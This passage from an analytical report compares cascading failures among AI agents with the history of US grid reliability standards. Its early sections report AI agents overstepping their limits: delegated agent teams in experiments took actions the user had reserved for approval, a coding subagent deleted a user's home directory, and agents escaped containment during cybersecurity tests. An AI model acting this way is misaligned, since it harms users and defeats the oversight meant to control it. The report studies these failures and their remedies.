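Some of the overlap could occur because the second agent inherits a mistake from the first, or because some tasks are hard for any model. But replacing one copy with a different model significantly reduced the association, which suggests that the shared model was part of the problem. Choosing a replacement from a different vendor made no significant further difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

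*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models, because only a few organizations can afford to build the best ones. Using different models would not remove every shared cause of failure. *Looking Forward* points out that failures can spread from hardware and system software to the agents that depend on them, so two agents with different models can still fail together if they rent servers from the same cloud company.

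### Authority that grows as agents pass work on

Mixing models can create a different problem when agents delegate. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, the user wants a batch of supplier payments checked and drafted but not issued, and the agents have access to the tool that issues them. The only pressure on the agents is to finish the job; nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it.

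Across 90,000 runs, team structure had a large effect on how often agents took reserved actions. A single agent took one in at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervision above the workers did so in 2.7% of tasks, and teams with three levels did so in 19.8%. Agents passed on the user's goal more reliably than the user's restrictions. Teams of equals stayed below 1% but completed only 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for the supervised teams. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

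When a strong model supervised weaker ones, the team overstepped in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team made up entirely of the strong model. A company could therefore test its own agent thoroughly, find that it rarely oversteps, and still connect it to other agents that make the combined system unsafe.

The most effective remedy compared every proposed action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions for every set of models tested and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points. The alternative was to pass a list of permissions down the chain, narrowing it at each handoff. That blocked so much legitimate work that completion fell by up to 36 points.

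### What has happened outside the laboratory

The clearest example of a cascade among different companies' software predates modern AI agents. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the crash as a feedback loop among trading algorithms, with trading volume almost eight times as high as at the same time the day before. Later research concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. In the 2003 blackout, relays similarly spread a failure that had started elsewhere.

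The crash shows that automated systems at separate firms can destabilize one another without exchanging messages, because each reacts to prices that the others have moved. It provides little evidence about how often language-model agents would do the same, since the trading programs followed much narrower strategies and acted faster than any person could supervise.

The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 arose from interactions among conventional automated programs, not AI agents, inside one company. Two programs updating the same address record for a database service left it blank, so other systems could no longer find the database. After the database came back, the software that manages Amazon's servers had such a large backlog that tasks timed out and rejoined the queue, much as in the payment example. The outage was a common-mode failure for Amazon's customers, who lost service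 together because they shared a supplier.

Incidents with AI agents have so far looked different. In July 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorized. This was a failure of delegated authority, but it happened on one user's computer.

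Pan and colleagues list several other failures. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government cited sources that did not exist. In each case, a single AI system's error reached people outside the company without passing through a second agent. In several cybersecurity tests for which developers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards, agents escaped containment and affected real systems. One of these incidents, in July 2026, was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a model evaluation by OpenAI. The harm crossed a company boundary through a containment failure, not a chain of agents.

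None of these incidents amounts to a large cascade among different companies' agents, but that is limited evidence of safety. Existing collections of agent incidents describe what went wrong but not how much the agents were used, so Pan and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate failure rates from them. A cascade like the battery shortage could also go unnoticed, because each company's records would look like ordinary trading.

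Much of the literature on large cascades therefore relies on scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a smart grid in which trading agents herd together and make electricity prices volatile, and a welfare system in which interacting agents end up scoring citizens implicitly. The scenarios draw on published research and help identify what could go wrong, but neither has been observed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes chaotic dynamics in mathematical models of learning agents, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. As of 2025, its contributors knew of no case in frontier AI systems.

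### From laboratory networks to markets and supply chains

The experiments mostly study teams of agents that share an owner, a task and instructions. Companies that trade with each other share none of these. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) limits its guidance to agents inside a single organization for this reason, and leaves business partnerships and competitive markets to future work.

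The laboratory tests probably exaggerate the danger in some ways. Vaid's agents could read their teammates' code, whereas companies rarely show partners how their agents work, although partners can learn some of this from prices, public marketplaces and shared software libraries. Companies also have safeguards that the test teams mostly lacked, such as credit checks, order limits and managers who must approve large purchases.

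In other ways, laboratory tests understate the risk of failure. Agents built to the same design avoid misunderstandings that would arise between agents built differently. In a small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained one driving model on American rules for emergency vehicles and another on Indian ones. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

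The remedies may also transfer less well than the faults to systems that span several companies. The defence that worked best for Xu and colleagues needs the user's original request, which a supplier's agent often won't see and the customer may want to keep confidential. Xie and colleagues stopped false claims from corrupting the final result in at least 89% of runs, but their software intercepted every message in the team and kept a history of each claim. When agents belong to different companies, no one can read all the messages.

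A bigger gap is that the experiments don't measure the effects of scarcity. They count how many agents adopt a claim, copy a cheat or exceed their authority. In the battery story, the damage comes from trucks and stock running out, which hurts a hospital group whether or not its own agent believes anything false. The flash crash and the power grid are better evidence for this kind of cascade than any of the team experiments. A good test would give agents from several makers limited money, stock and transport, and measure whether the effects of one wrong order grow or die out. The test would have to be simplified, since *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* judges simulating a large population of the most advanced agents too expensive and suggests using smaller models as stand-ins.

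The laboratory evidence supports the claim that faults can spread between agents, and that this is more likely under conditions such as apparent authority, a central position or a long chain of delegation. It does not support an estimate of how large cascades in commerce would be. If an agent's error reaches six trading partners and a third of them act on it, roughly the acceptance rate that Niu and colleagues measured, then λ is 2 and a cascade could spread through much of the market. If order limits and human approvals stop three quarters of those errors, λ falls to 0.5 and the average cascade involves two companies, including the one that started it. Nobody has yet measured how many such errors ordinary business controls stop.

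## How did grid rules go from voluntary to mandatory?

US power companies shared written operating rules for 45 years before the law required them to follow any. Most of the standards that became enforceable in 2007 were reworked versions of rules the industry already had. Giving somebody the power to enforce them was the hard part. Since 2007, the enforcers have had trouble keeping the rules up to date.

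### Peer pressure

In 1962, utilities with linked networks formed the North American Power Systems Interconnection Committee, an informal group that wrote voluntary operating guides. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) starts its history of the standards with that committee. First and Faugust are both lawyers at FERC, so they know the subject well but see it from the regulator's side.

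The guides did not prevent the blackout of 9 November 1965, which began much like the four-line example. A backup relay tripped one of five lines towards Toronto, and the other four then tripped within about 2.5 seconds, according to the 2003 blackout task force's review of earlier blackouts.

A 1967 bill in Congress would have created a council on power coordination. It failed, but it prompted the industry to set up its own council, according to NERC's *Milestones*, a timeline of the standards. The industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, the original NERC, on 1 June 1968, with nine regional organizations under it. Members submitted their own reliability criteria, which the council developed into common, voluntary criteria.

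First and Faugust write that compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Both had some effect while each utility had a monopoly in its territory. A utility whose neglect caused problems for its neighbours would have to face them at the next meeting, and it would want their help in its next emergency. Extra maintenance lost it no sales to its neighbours, and it could usually pass the cost on to its customers.

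In 1987 NERC renamed its operating guides "policies" and divided their contents into requirements, worded as things a utility "shall" do, and guidelines, worded as things it "should" do. There was no penalty for ignoring either kind. The federal government also had no power to enforce reliability standards. After a 1977 blackout in New York City, Congress allowed the government to propose voluntary standards, but it never proposed any.

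### Why competition weakened the arrangement

During the 1990s Congress and FERC opened the high-voltage network to competing sellers of power, so neighbouring utilities could now be rivals. In the four-line example, the N-1 rule allows 300 MW to flow to the city, but the lines can carry 320 MW as long as nothing fails. A monopolist has little reason to risk sending the extra 20 MW, but a company in a competitive market may lose those sales to a rival if it obeys the rule and can gain them if it doesn't. If a line fails while the company is exceeding the limit, many of the people who lose power will be other companies' customers.

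In 1992, NERC's board stated for the first time that compliance with its rules should be mandatory, although it had no authority to require it. In 1997, two expert panels, one convened by the US Department of Energy and the other by NERC, agreed that voluntary rules would not work in a competitive market and that a federal law was needed. The department's panel made 28 recommendations in its final report, 15 of which concerned turning NERC into a body that could enforce its rules.

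NERC's own panel wanted an organization with the authority to set and enforce standards, run by a board independent of the industry and subject to federal oversight. It also wanted the industry to keep regulating itself, so that the people writing the rules would understand the engineering. The design drew heavily on US finance, where bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange disciplined their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

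An industry can have reason to ask for penalties against itself, because no company wants to be the only one that follows the rules. A company that already spends money on reliability gains when its rivals have to spend it too, and even a careless company is better off if its neighbours are careful.

### Fines by contract

Two blackouts hit the western US grid in the summer of 1996. In the larger one, on 10 August, power lines in the Pacific Northwest sagged into trees and set off a cascade of failures that cut off about 7.5 million customers. According to NERC's timeline, the blackouts prompted some members of the Western Systems Coordinating Council, the regional reliability body, to sign agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards. These agreements partly substituted for a law by making the standards enforceable against the utilities that signed.

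These agreements fell between the voluntary and mandatory regimes. A utility could choose whether to sign, but once it signed, a breach would cost it money. The utilities did not have to wait for Congress to act, and they could limit the agreements to standards clear enough to support a fine.

The contracts bound only the utilities that signed them. A utility that refused to sign was still connected to the others and could still black them out. The utilities most willing to sign were presumably also those most confident of complying, so the contracts may have missed the companies that most needed them. Companies that run AI agents could copy the arrangement without new legislation, but they would have the same problem unless signing were a condition of connecting.

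### Seven violations and no penalties

The seven violations of NERC's voluntary rules in the 2003 blackout involved three organizations, according to the list in the task force's final report.

FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio:

- did not return its network to a secure state after losing the Harding–Chamberlin line;
- did not adequately tell its neighbours about the emergency;
- did not use its state estimator and contingency analysis to assess the state of the network;
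- gave its operators monitoring equipment that was not good enough to draw their attention to the trouble.

MISO, its reliability coordinator:

- did not notify other coordinators of potential problems;
- relied on data that was not current to oversee the network in real time.

MISO and PJM, the neighbouring coordinator:

- had no joint procedure for a problem that one of them saw in the other's area, near their shared boundary.

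None of the seven violations concerned trees, although contact with trees disabled all three of the big lines whose loss set off the cascade. Enforcing the 2003 rules more strictly would therefore have done little about a central cause of the blackout, which the tree-trimming standard now addresses.

Nobody could fine any of the three organizations. NERC was a private council with no legal authority over its members, FERC mainly regulated energy markets, and the western contracts did not cover Ohio. The threat of a fine would not have helped much on the afternoon of the blackout, because the operators didn't know they had a problem. The case for penalties is that fines would have given companies a reason to fix weak monitoring and missing procedures in the years before.

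The task force concluded that making the standards mandatory and enforceable was the most important step the US government could take to prevent future blackouts.

### A law that waited six years

NERC, its members and the Department of Energy had already written a suitable proposed law by combining the best parts of several drafts. NERC's board approved the text on 1 February 1999. The proposal's supporters included investor-owned utilities, public power companies, rural cooperatives, large industrial customers and Enron.

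First and Faugust describe two disputes that slowed the drafting, one over how NERC would share its work with regional bodies and the other over the balance between federal and state authority. After 1999, the text seems to have stalled mainly because its backers got it into several bills that would also have restructured the electricity industry, and Congress passed none of them.

The 2003 blackout created the political pressure that had been missing, but Congress still took two years to act. The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 added NERC's text to the Federal Power Act, almost word for word, as section 215. An agreed text, a willing industry and two expert panels had not been enough without a disaster. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that good arguments alone would get a similar law passed for AI agents.

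NERC used the interval to prepare rules that could be enforced. A rule that a utility should have adequate monitoring is hard to enforce, because the utility and the enforcer can disagree about what is adequate. By November 2004, NERC had turned its policies into 90 measurable standards, called Version 0. These took effect on 1 April 2005, but compliance was still voluntary.

### How section 215 works

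Section 215 requires FERC to certify a single organization to develop and enforce the standards, and in 2006 FERC chose NERC. A standard then normally goes through these steps:

1. NERC assembles a drafting team, made up largely of experts from the industry, and publishes a draft for comment.
2. The industry votes on the draft, which normally needs a two-thirds majority. NERC's board then decides whether to adopt it.
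3. FERC reviews the standard. To approve it, FERC has to find that it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest.
4. If FERC approves the standard, it becomes binding. If FERC disapproves of any part of it, FERC has to send it back to NERC.
5. NERC and its regional bodies, of which there are now six, monitor compliance and can penalize violations, subject to FERC's review.

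FERC can't write or edit a standard. The law also requires it to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition. If FERC thinks the grid needs a rule that doesn't exist, it can order NERC to submit one on that subject by a deadline. NERC may then propose a different solution from the one FERC had in mind, as long as it works equally well.

This limited role has some force because FERC does not accept just any compromise. In 2006 it warned that it would not approve a standard based on the least effective practice in the industry if that practice did not protect the grid. By 2025, however, it had sent back only three standards and four smaller items, such as interpretations of existing standards. It usually approves a standard and orders improvements at the same time.

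FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (March 2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards in the first set NERC proposed. FERC ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83, partly to reflect lessons from the 2003 blackout. It approved them anyway because a flawed rule could be enforced while NERC worked on a better one. The other 24 standards remained pending until NERC supplied more information. The 83 approved standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007.

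#### Who has to comply

A company's duties depend on what it does on the grid. NERC keeps a registry that lists each company under one or more functions, such as generator owner or transmission operator, and every standard names the functions it applies to. A company on the registry is called a registered entity.

Coverage also depends on size. The standards generally cover transmission lines that operate at 100 kilovolts or more, and the registry's threshold for individual generators is roughly 20 megawatts. NERC can also register a smaller company if it can reasonably show that the company is material to the grid's reliability. A company that disagrees can appeal to NERC and then to FERC, but companies have filed only about 35 appeals since 2007. For most of that time, the registry held between 1,200 and 1,400 companies.

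Standards under Section 215 can't require a company to build new lines or power stations, a limit that matters for anyone who wants to copy the law. The law therefore governs how companies plan and run what they have, and leaves most decisions about how much to build to others.

#### What a violation can cost

FERC set the legal maximum penalty for 2025 at $1,584,648 per violation per day. NERC's guidelines, last updated in 2021, list a maximum of $1,291,894. At that lower rate, a 30-day violation could in theory cost a company almost $39 million.

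### When the regulated companies vote

The ballot gives engineers who run the grid a chance to catch unworkable rules, and companies are more likely to accept a standard they voted for. But companies can also use the ballot to delay or vote down a standard they would have to follow.

Delay was a problem almost from the start. FERC's 2007 decision contained more than 330 instructions to improve standards. NERC had expected to finish most standards within 12 months and the complicated ones within 15. By 2010 the average was 21.7 months, and NERC had dealt with only about 15% of the instructions. Companies also complained that FERC's orders were too prescriptive and that the drafting teams took their experts away from their regular jobs.

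In March 2010 FERC objected that voters could block a standard it had ordered, and cited a project where they had done so indefinitely. It told NERC to change its procedures. NERC and the trade associations replied that FERC was trying to dictate what the standards said. FERC answered that NERC had to respond to an order but could decide how.

The resulting rule, approved in 2011, gave NERC's board three options when a ballot stalls. The board can return the draft to the standards committee with instructions, hold a technical conference followed by a new vote with a 60% threshold, or have a compliant draft prepared without waiting for voters to agree. By March 2016, NERC had dealt with 773 of the 819 instructions FERC had issued.

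#### Cold weather

The board's new power helped only when FERC had ordered a standard. For most of a decade, both bodies were content to leave cold weather to voluntary advice, so the power did nothing about that risk.

After a 2011 cold spell in the Southwest affected the grid, NERC started work on a standard to protect power plants from freezing. It dropped the project after one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority in 2013 and judged that guidelines were adequate. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps. As of 2019, a third of the generator owners and operators in one survey still had no provisions for winter. NERC had begun a new standards project by then but had not finished it when extreme cold struck Texas in February 2021. Grid operators had to make the largest controlled power cuts in US history, and hundreds of people died.

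NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards in June 2021, ten years after the cold spell in the Southwest. FERC approved a second set in 2023 but found one exemption so open-ended that plant owners could excuse themselves from installing freeze protection. It ordered NERC to write objective criteria for the exemption and to shorten the five-year compliance period for existing plants.

#### Solar, wind and battery plants

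Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. Inverters can react to a brief disturbance by cutting their output or disconnecting. At least a dozen NERC reports describe groups of plants reacting this way after a single ordinary fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally. The generators that disconnected too early in 2003 caused the same kind of problem.

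In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for these plants and submit them in three batches, due in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The first batch included a ride-through standard, which requires a plant to stay connected and keep supplying power through short disturbances. The standard failed several ballots. Voters could not agree on how many existing plants to exempt because their hardware would make compliance prohibitively expensive.

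With FERC's deadline approaching, NERC's board used its 2011 power for the first time and called a technical conference, which met in September 2024. After further changes, the draft passed a ballot, and NERC submitted it on 4 November. The board did not have to override the voters, but they may have agreed partly because they knew it could.

Putting the standard into practice took longer. In August 2026, Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, noted that a guide on enforcement discretion for the ride-through standard had just appeared and that an implementation guide was still in draft. The later batches have gone more smoothly. NERC submitted five standards in the second batch on 4 November 2025 (FERC, 2026), and FERC approved them the following February.

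Meanwhile NERC had widened its board's power. Since November 2023 the board has been able to order a standard "in extraordinary circumstances" when the normal process fails to produce one, even if FERC has not asked for it. The industry still votes on changes to the manual that governs the process. One recent set passed on a second ballot by 183 votes to 7, according to RTO Insider's *NERC’s Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*.

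### Bringing in data centres

The newest candidates for registration are large data centres, including those that train and run AI models. NERC is concerned with the electricity they use, not with how the models behave.

Behr (2026), in *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, describes a 2024 incident in Virginia in which a transmission outage caused a sharp voltage spike. Dozens of data centres automatically switched to backup power to protect their chips and cooling systems, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. The grid coped with the sudden surplus, but NERC judged that the same event in a cluster of much larger data centres would carry an unacceptable risk of cascading failure. AI training adds to the difficulty because a large data centre's demand can drop by 300 MW within moments at the end of a training phase and then jump back.

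NERC again began with advice, issuing an alert in September 2025. A later paper from one of its working groups discussed voluntary cooperation but said that enforceable standards might be needed instead. In March 2026 NERC authorized work on mandatory standards. The main association of investor-owned utilities wanted data centres to face requirements like those for power plants. The Data Center Coalition declined to say whether it supported mandatory standards. It said that data centres and power companies were already sharing more information, and that this had helped prevent new incidents.

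In May NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind. Latitude Media reported that the alert called for seven "essential" actions, including collecting more data on large computing loads and installing high-speed monitors at certain data centres. It was aimed at utilities and grid operators, who had until 3 August to respond. NERC had only non-binding guidelines for data-centre companies.

A FERC decision from 20 years earlier made it possible to register those companies without a new law. Section 215 covers "users" of the bulk power system but does not define the word. In 2006 NERC proposed a definition, and FERC rejected it because it might have left out a large industrial customer that took power directly from the system and could affect its reliability.

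On 16 July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year. NERC already planned to meet that date, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give. Six days later, despite the extra cooperation, data centres in Northern Virginia dropped 3.8 GW of demand, about two and a half times as much as in 2024. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that it was the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid there.

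#### What the first standards cover

NERC changed its plans during consultation. Its first draft, in April, proposed a single new category of registered entity. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) lists thresholds of 20 MW of demand and a 60 kV connection. In August, NERC (2026) proposed two categories instead, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. A presentation by NERC (2026) gave higher thresholds of 50 MW and 100 kV.

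The higher thresholds spare smaller companies the cost of compliance, but they are poorly suited to incidents like those in Virginia, where the danger came from many data centres reacting together. Thirty 49 MW sites could drop 1,470 MW, nearly as much as in 2024, without any of them meeting the size threshold. NERC could still try to register some of them as material to reliability. FERC accepted a similar argument when it had NERC register smaller solar, wind and battery plants because of their combined effect, which helped push the registry above 1,800 companies.

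NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists three new standards for data centres:

- CLO-001 covers the studies and modelling data needed to connect a data centre to the grid.
- CLO-002 covers operating data and communications.
- CLO-003 covers the coordination of protective equipment and the monitoring of disturbances.

With these, grid operators should know much more about what data centres are likely to do. None is a ride-through standard, so they might not have prevented the July incident. Texas RE lists a standard on how data centres perform during disturbances as part of a second phase of work in 2027.

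The three standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Texas RE expected FERC's approval in the first quarter of 2027. Data centres therefore did not have to comply with any of the new standards as of early December 2026.

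NERC went from authorizing the work to submitting the standards in eight months. That is fast for NERC, and it required repeated incidents and a federal deadline. It is still slow for AI, where a company may replace the model behind its agents more than once in that time. The voluntary regime could put a new rule into effect sooner but could not enforce it.

| | Voluntary regime (1968–2007) | Mandatory regime (since June 2007) |
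|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | NERC, drawing on its members' own criteria | NERC drafts and the industry votes. FERC approves, sends back or orders a standard, but can't write one. |
| Who has to comply | Nobody by US law; some western utilities by contract after the 1996 blackouts | Every registered entity, for the standards that match its functions |
| What happens after a breach | Pressure from other utilities; fines only under the western contracts | Penalties of up to about $1.3 million per violation per day under NERC's guidelines |
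| Speed | No outside approval needed. Version 0 took effect less than two months after NERC's board adopted it. | An average of 21.7 months per standard by 2010; eight months for the first data-centre standards, before FERC's review |

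## Did mandatory standards make the grid more reliable?

North America has had no blackout on the scale of August 2003 since the standards became enforceable in June 2007. The standards probably deserve some of the credit, but the record is too short and too poorly kept to show how much. The best evidence is on the narrower problem of power plants freezing, where the improvement began before the relevant standards took effect.

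### Why the record is hard to read

If we count the blackouts of 1977, 1996 and 2003 as large, there were three in the just under 42 years between the 1965 blackout and June 2007, or one every 14 years. At that rate, we would expect 1.4 more on average in the 19 and a half years since then. If such blackouts follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of having none in that time is e^(−1.4), or about 25%. So a period this long without a large blackout would be unremarkable even if the standards had no effect. It would have to last until about 2049 for that chance to fall to 5%.

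Blackouts also vary so much in size that a trend can depend on the year it starts. *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?*, an article in POWER Magazine, charts the load lost each year, and the 2003 blackout is too large for its bar to fit. Almost any trend that starts in 2003 will therefore look like an improvement.

The grid itself also changed as gas, wind and solar plants replaced many coal plants and operators got better monitoring. The 2003 blackout would have led many utilities to trim their trees more carefully even without a law. The standards also took effect across the continental United States on the same day, so there was no region without them to serve as a comparison.

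Even counting blackouts is difficult. The US Department of Energy and NERC each keep records of major disturbances, but both sets began as emergency notices, which companies file while they are still trying to restore power. *Understanding Bulk Power Reliability* (Fisher, Eto and LaCommare, 2012) compared the two sets for 2000 to 2009. For 2009, nine large events in the department's records were missing from NERC's, and three in NERC's were missing from the department's. One event had 8,110 affected customers in one set and 88,110 in the other. In some years, the two sets differed by as much as 54% on how often the average customer lost power.

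The department's staff also told the researchers that companies reported many more events in 2007, when NERC made reporting mandatory. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2007 would therefore be biased against the standards, because the new regime also made more failures visible. Fisher and colleagues found several studies in which researchers had used such records to argue that blackouts were becoming more frequent, without checking whether reporting had improved. A similar regime for AI agents would have the same problem unless somebody collected incident reports on fixed terms for some years before the rules became binding.

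Newer records may also contain errors. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 828.1 gigawatt-hours of unserved energy for 2020, a year with only 22 hours of operator-ordered power cuts. That implies an average cut of nearly 38,000 MW, much more than operators cut at the peak of the 2021 Texas disaster, so the units are probably wrong.

Statistics on how often customers lose power don't help much either. Less than 1% of interruptions start in the bulk power system, according to Hartman (2024) in *Letter to House Oversight on Grid Reliability*. Most of the rest start on local distribution lines, which NERC's standards do not cover. Even if the standards halved the number of bulk-system failures, the average customer would hardly notice, except in the rare year with a huge blackout.

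### Signs of an effect

McAllister and Dawson (2010) gave an early favourable verdict in *Restoring Faith in the Bulk-Power System*. They wrote that no outage like those of 1965, 1977 and 2003 had yet occurred when an entity was in full compliance with the standards. The standards had then been enforceable for less than three years.

The blackout of 8 September 2011 is a partial counterexample. A single high-voltage line in Arizona tripped, and within 11 minutes a cascade had cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and northwestern Mexico. The N-1 rule was legally binding by then, but the network was not meeting it. FERC and NERC later penalized several of the organizations involved for violations.

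McAllister and Dawson's statement is still technically true, because the entities were not in full compliance. But it is weak evidence that the standards work, because violations are common. Wiseman and Sullivan report in *NERC's Reliability Assurance Initiative* that NERC processed 5,115 confirmed violations between June 2007 and the end of 2012, so an investigator who examines a large network after a blackout is likely to find one. It would be more informative to know whether companies with fewer violations start fewer outages.

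Some of NERC's own measures come closer to what the standards are meant to affect. One counts transmission failures that cut off customers, excluding those caused by weather. In 2016 NERC rated the trend as improving. More recently, NERC reported that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe. Hurricane Helene in 2024 caused 431 automatic transmission outages, the most in any event since at least 2015, but the system recovered in half the average time for earlier hurricanes of similar strength. NERC regulates the system it is reporting on, although its reports also include unfavourable figures.

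The broader indicators look less encouraging:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in which operators cut off customers | 22 | 71 | 56.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Severity index, total for the year | 477.9 | 536.6 | 519.3 | 471.7 | 493.0 |

The severity index, which combines each day's losses of generation, transmission and customer load, was slightly higher (worse) in 2024 than in 2020. The hours of power cuts fell, but they depend heavily on a few storms. The four worst days of the five years came from two cold spells, in February 2021 and December 2022.

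NERC's 2026 edition, which covers 2025, is also mixed. The American Public Power Association reports that conventional power plants performed better in the hardest winter week of the year, partly because companies had protected them against cold. But over the whole year, breakdowns and other forced outages took 9.2% of conventional capacity out of service, compared with a historical norm of 7% to 8%. Utility Dive quotes NERC's explanation that many coal plants are over 40 years old and that owners now start and stop large coal and gas plants far more often than the designers intended.

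#### Trees and relays

Trees and relays matter more to cascades, because trees disabled the first big lines in 2003 and relays did the most to spread the failure. Vegetation was still the second-largest trigger of transmission outages on the most extreme days of 2024, after the weather. But that ranking is a poor measure of the tree-trimming standard, which mainly requires companies to keep trees from growing into their lines, because hurricanes also blow trees onto lines from land the companies don't control. A better measure is the number of lines that fail because a company let trees grow underneath them, as FirstEnergy did.

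Relay errors are easier to interpret. The *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, which oversees grid reliability in the West, tracks how often protective equipment operates when it shouldn't or fails to operate when it should. The rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, which WECC considers favourable. One quarter of data from one region isn't enough to tell how much the standards contributed. But relay settings are probably the most direct way for a standard to limit a cascade, since a healthy line that stays connected doesn't shift its load onto other lines.

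### Were they worth the cost?

Steve Huntoon, a lawyer who has represented large energy companies, argued in Public Utilities Fortnightly that the standards had made little measurable difference to reliability. He thought the reduction in lost load had been small and of little value, and that standards could prevent or reduce relatively few outages. He also thought they imposed costs, including for infrastructure, and might have adverse consequences. He wanted regulators to start with the causes of outages, work backwards, and apply a true cost-benefit analysis.

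Newer data partly support him. The severity index shows no clear improvement, and plants broke down more often in 2025. Hartman's figure also fits his point that standards can reach only a few outages. But the number of outages is the wrong measure if the aim is to prevent rare disasters, and "little measurable impact" can mean the measurements are poor. With records as patchy as those Fisher and colleagues examined, moderately effective standards and useless ones could look much the same.

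Some of the costs are easier to estimate. POWER Magazine's ten-year review put the typical cost of managing compliance at $40,000 to $50,000 for a small company and hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large transmission company. NERC's enforcement program had assessed about $47.8 million in penalties by the end of 2016, and companies faced additional penalties in cases involving FERC. In 2024 FERC estimated that the paperwork for nearly all the nationwide standards took about 1.1 million hours. If that is an annual figure and an hour costs $100, the paperwork costs about $110 million a year.

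The 2003 blackout caused about $10 billion in economic losses, according to First and Faugust. The paperwork would pay for itself if the standards prevented one blackout of that size every 90 years. But companies also pay for tree trimming, training and new equipment. If those brought the total to $1 billion a year, the standards would have to prevent one such blackout every decade to break even, which is more often than blackouts of that size ever happened.

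The answer depends heavily on costs that nobody has measured well. In 2016 NERC ran a pilot study on the costs and benefits of one planning standard. Companies' answers ranged from one extra full-time employee to "considerable costs".

*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* instead argues that the problem lies partly in what the rules cover, because NERC's standards have not kept pace with climate change and a competitive industry. Both criticisms could be right. An enforcer can spend a lot on trivial breaches while the industry has no binding rule on a major danger, as happened with cold weather. Wiseman and Sullivan report that NERC later judged only 1.6% of the early violations, about 80, to have had a serious effect on reliability.

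### Freezing power plants, 2011 to 2026

Cold weather is a better test of their effect than large cascades are, because severe cold returns every few years and the standards took effect on known dates.

| Cold spell | NERC winter standards in force | Power cuts ordered by operators |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011, Southwest | None | About 4,000 MW in Texas |
| February 2021, Winter Storm Uri | None, only voluntary guidance | 23,418 MW |
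| December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott | None; the first set was approved but not yet in force | 5,400 MW |
| January 2024, Winter Storms Gerri and Heather | Winter plans, staff training and data for grid operators (since April 2023) | None |
| January 2025, a series of storms | The same, plus freeze protection (since October 2024) | None |
| January 2026, Winter Storm Fern | The same, with a revised freeze-protection standard (since October 2025) | None |

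FERC and NERC recommended better winter preparation after the 2011 failures, but plant owners did not have to follow the advice. Equipment froze again during Winter Storm Uri, and the official report highlighted electric and gas companies' failure to prepare, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Release Final Texas Storm Report*. This is strong evidence that voluntary guidance was not enough, even though the industry had been told what went wrong in 2011 and how to fix it.

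It is harder to show that the mandatory standards then solved the problem. About 91 GW of generation was unexpectedly offline during Winter Storm Elliott, but the storm came too early to test the standards because plant owners did not yet have to follow any of the new NERC rules.

Texas had already passed its own law in 2021, which required power plants to prepare for winter and allowed large fines for those that didn't. Texas got through Winter Storm Elliott without ordering power cuts, while utilities in the Southeast, which had no such law, had to cut customers off. This looks like evidence for mandatory rules, though not for NERC's, but it is only suggestive because the storm mainly hit the eastern grid rather than Texas's.

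The grid did better everywhere in the next winter storms. In January 2024 operators declared five alerts at the highest level, which means they are cutting customers off or expect to, but they didn't have to cut anyone off. Utility Dive reported that about 71 GW of generation was unexpectedly offline in January 2025, 22% less than during Elliott, although the cold covered more of the country. Texas RE reported that Texas met a winter peak of 80,376 MW that February with about 9.9% in reserve.

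Most of the improvement therefore came before the freeze-protection standard had been in force for a full winter. Owners may have acted early because they knew the rule was coming, which would still be an effect of the standard. They may also have acted because they had seen what happened in Texas. The dates alone can't separate these explanations.

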